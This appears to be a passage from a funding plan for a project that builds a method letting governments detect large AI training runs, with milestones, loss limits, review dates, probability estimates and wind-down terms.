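|---|---|
| Final goal | Prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence, mainly by helping to make a binding ban possible |
| Goal for June 30, 2028 | Engineers from at least four governments have used a method that detects a large training run without revealing commercial secrets |
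| First steps | In January and February, the engineers run a mock inspection on invented data. From March, the former officials show the method to ten named ministries. The lawyers fit it to MIRI's draft treaty and don't write a new one |
| Partners | A data center's owner who lends the building, a university that lends sensors, and a Canadian official who sends an observer. The group leaves the briefing of lawmakers to ControlAI |
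| Loss limit | $0.9 million for each six months, with $0.3 million kept for closing down. A separate limit covers harm to other people |
| Review on June 30, 2027 | At least four of the ten ministries have assigned an engineer |
| Review on December 31, 2027 | Outside engineers have tried to hide a large training run from the method and failed |
| What ends the project | The group misses either milestone, another organization has a better method ready, or advisers find a serious danger that the group can't remove |

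The first review uses the milestone with the 60% and 15% estimates, so a group that passes it has about a 17% chance of winning. The December test is designed so that nearly every winning method should pass it. If 98% of winning campaigns and half of losing ones would pass, passing raises the chance of winning to 29%, and failing lowers it to 0.8%, which is below the 1.5% needed to justify spending the last $0.9 million.

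The funder should choose a reviewer who had no part in approving the grant and doesn't work for the group. The reviewer asks the ministries directly whether they have assigned an engineer, and the funder pays for the next six months only after the reviewer confirms that at least four have. Anyone who wants a lower threshold has to say so before January.

Two kinds of news would bring a review forward. If the United States and China begin talks about inspections, or an accident makes other governments want them, the reviewer and the group should estimate the chances again within two weeks, since the old figures would no longer apply. If the leader of a major party endorses a ban, the group should consider moving all twelve people to the campaign for it. The group can't postpone a review because of any other surprise, however promising.

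The eighteen months may also be too long. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, so the former officials start visiting ministries in March, before the sensors are finished. They can show a rough version and say what doesn't work yet.

If the project ends early, the $0.3 million covers two months' pay and the cost of passing on the work. The group would give another team its sensors and each ministry's reasons for saying no. It would publish its failed methods only after a security engineer had checked that they wouldn't help anyone hide a training run.
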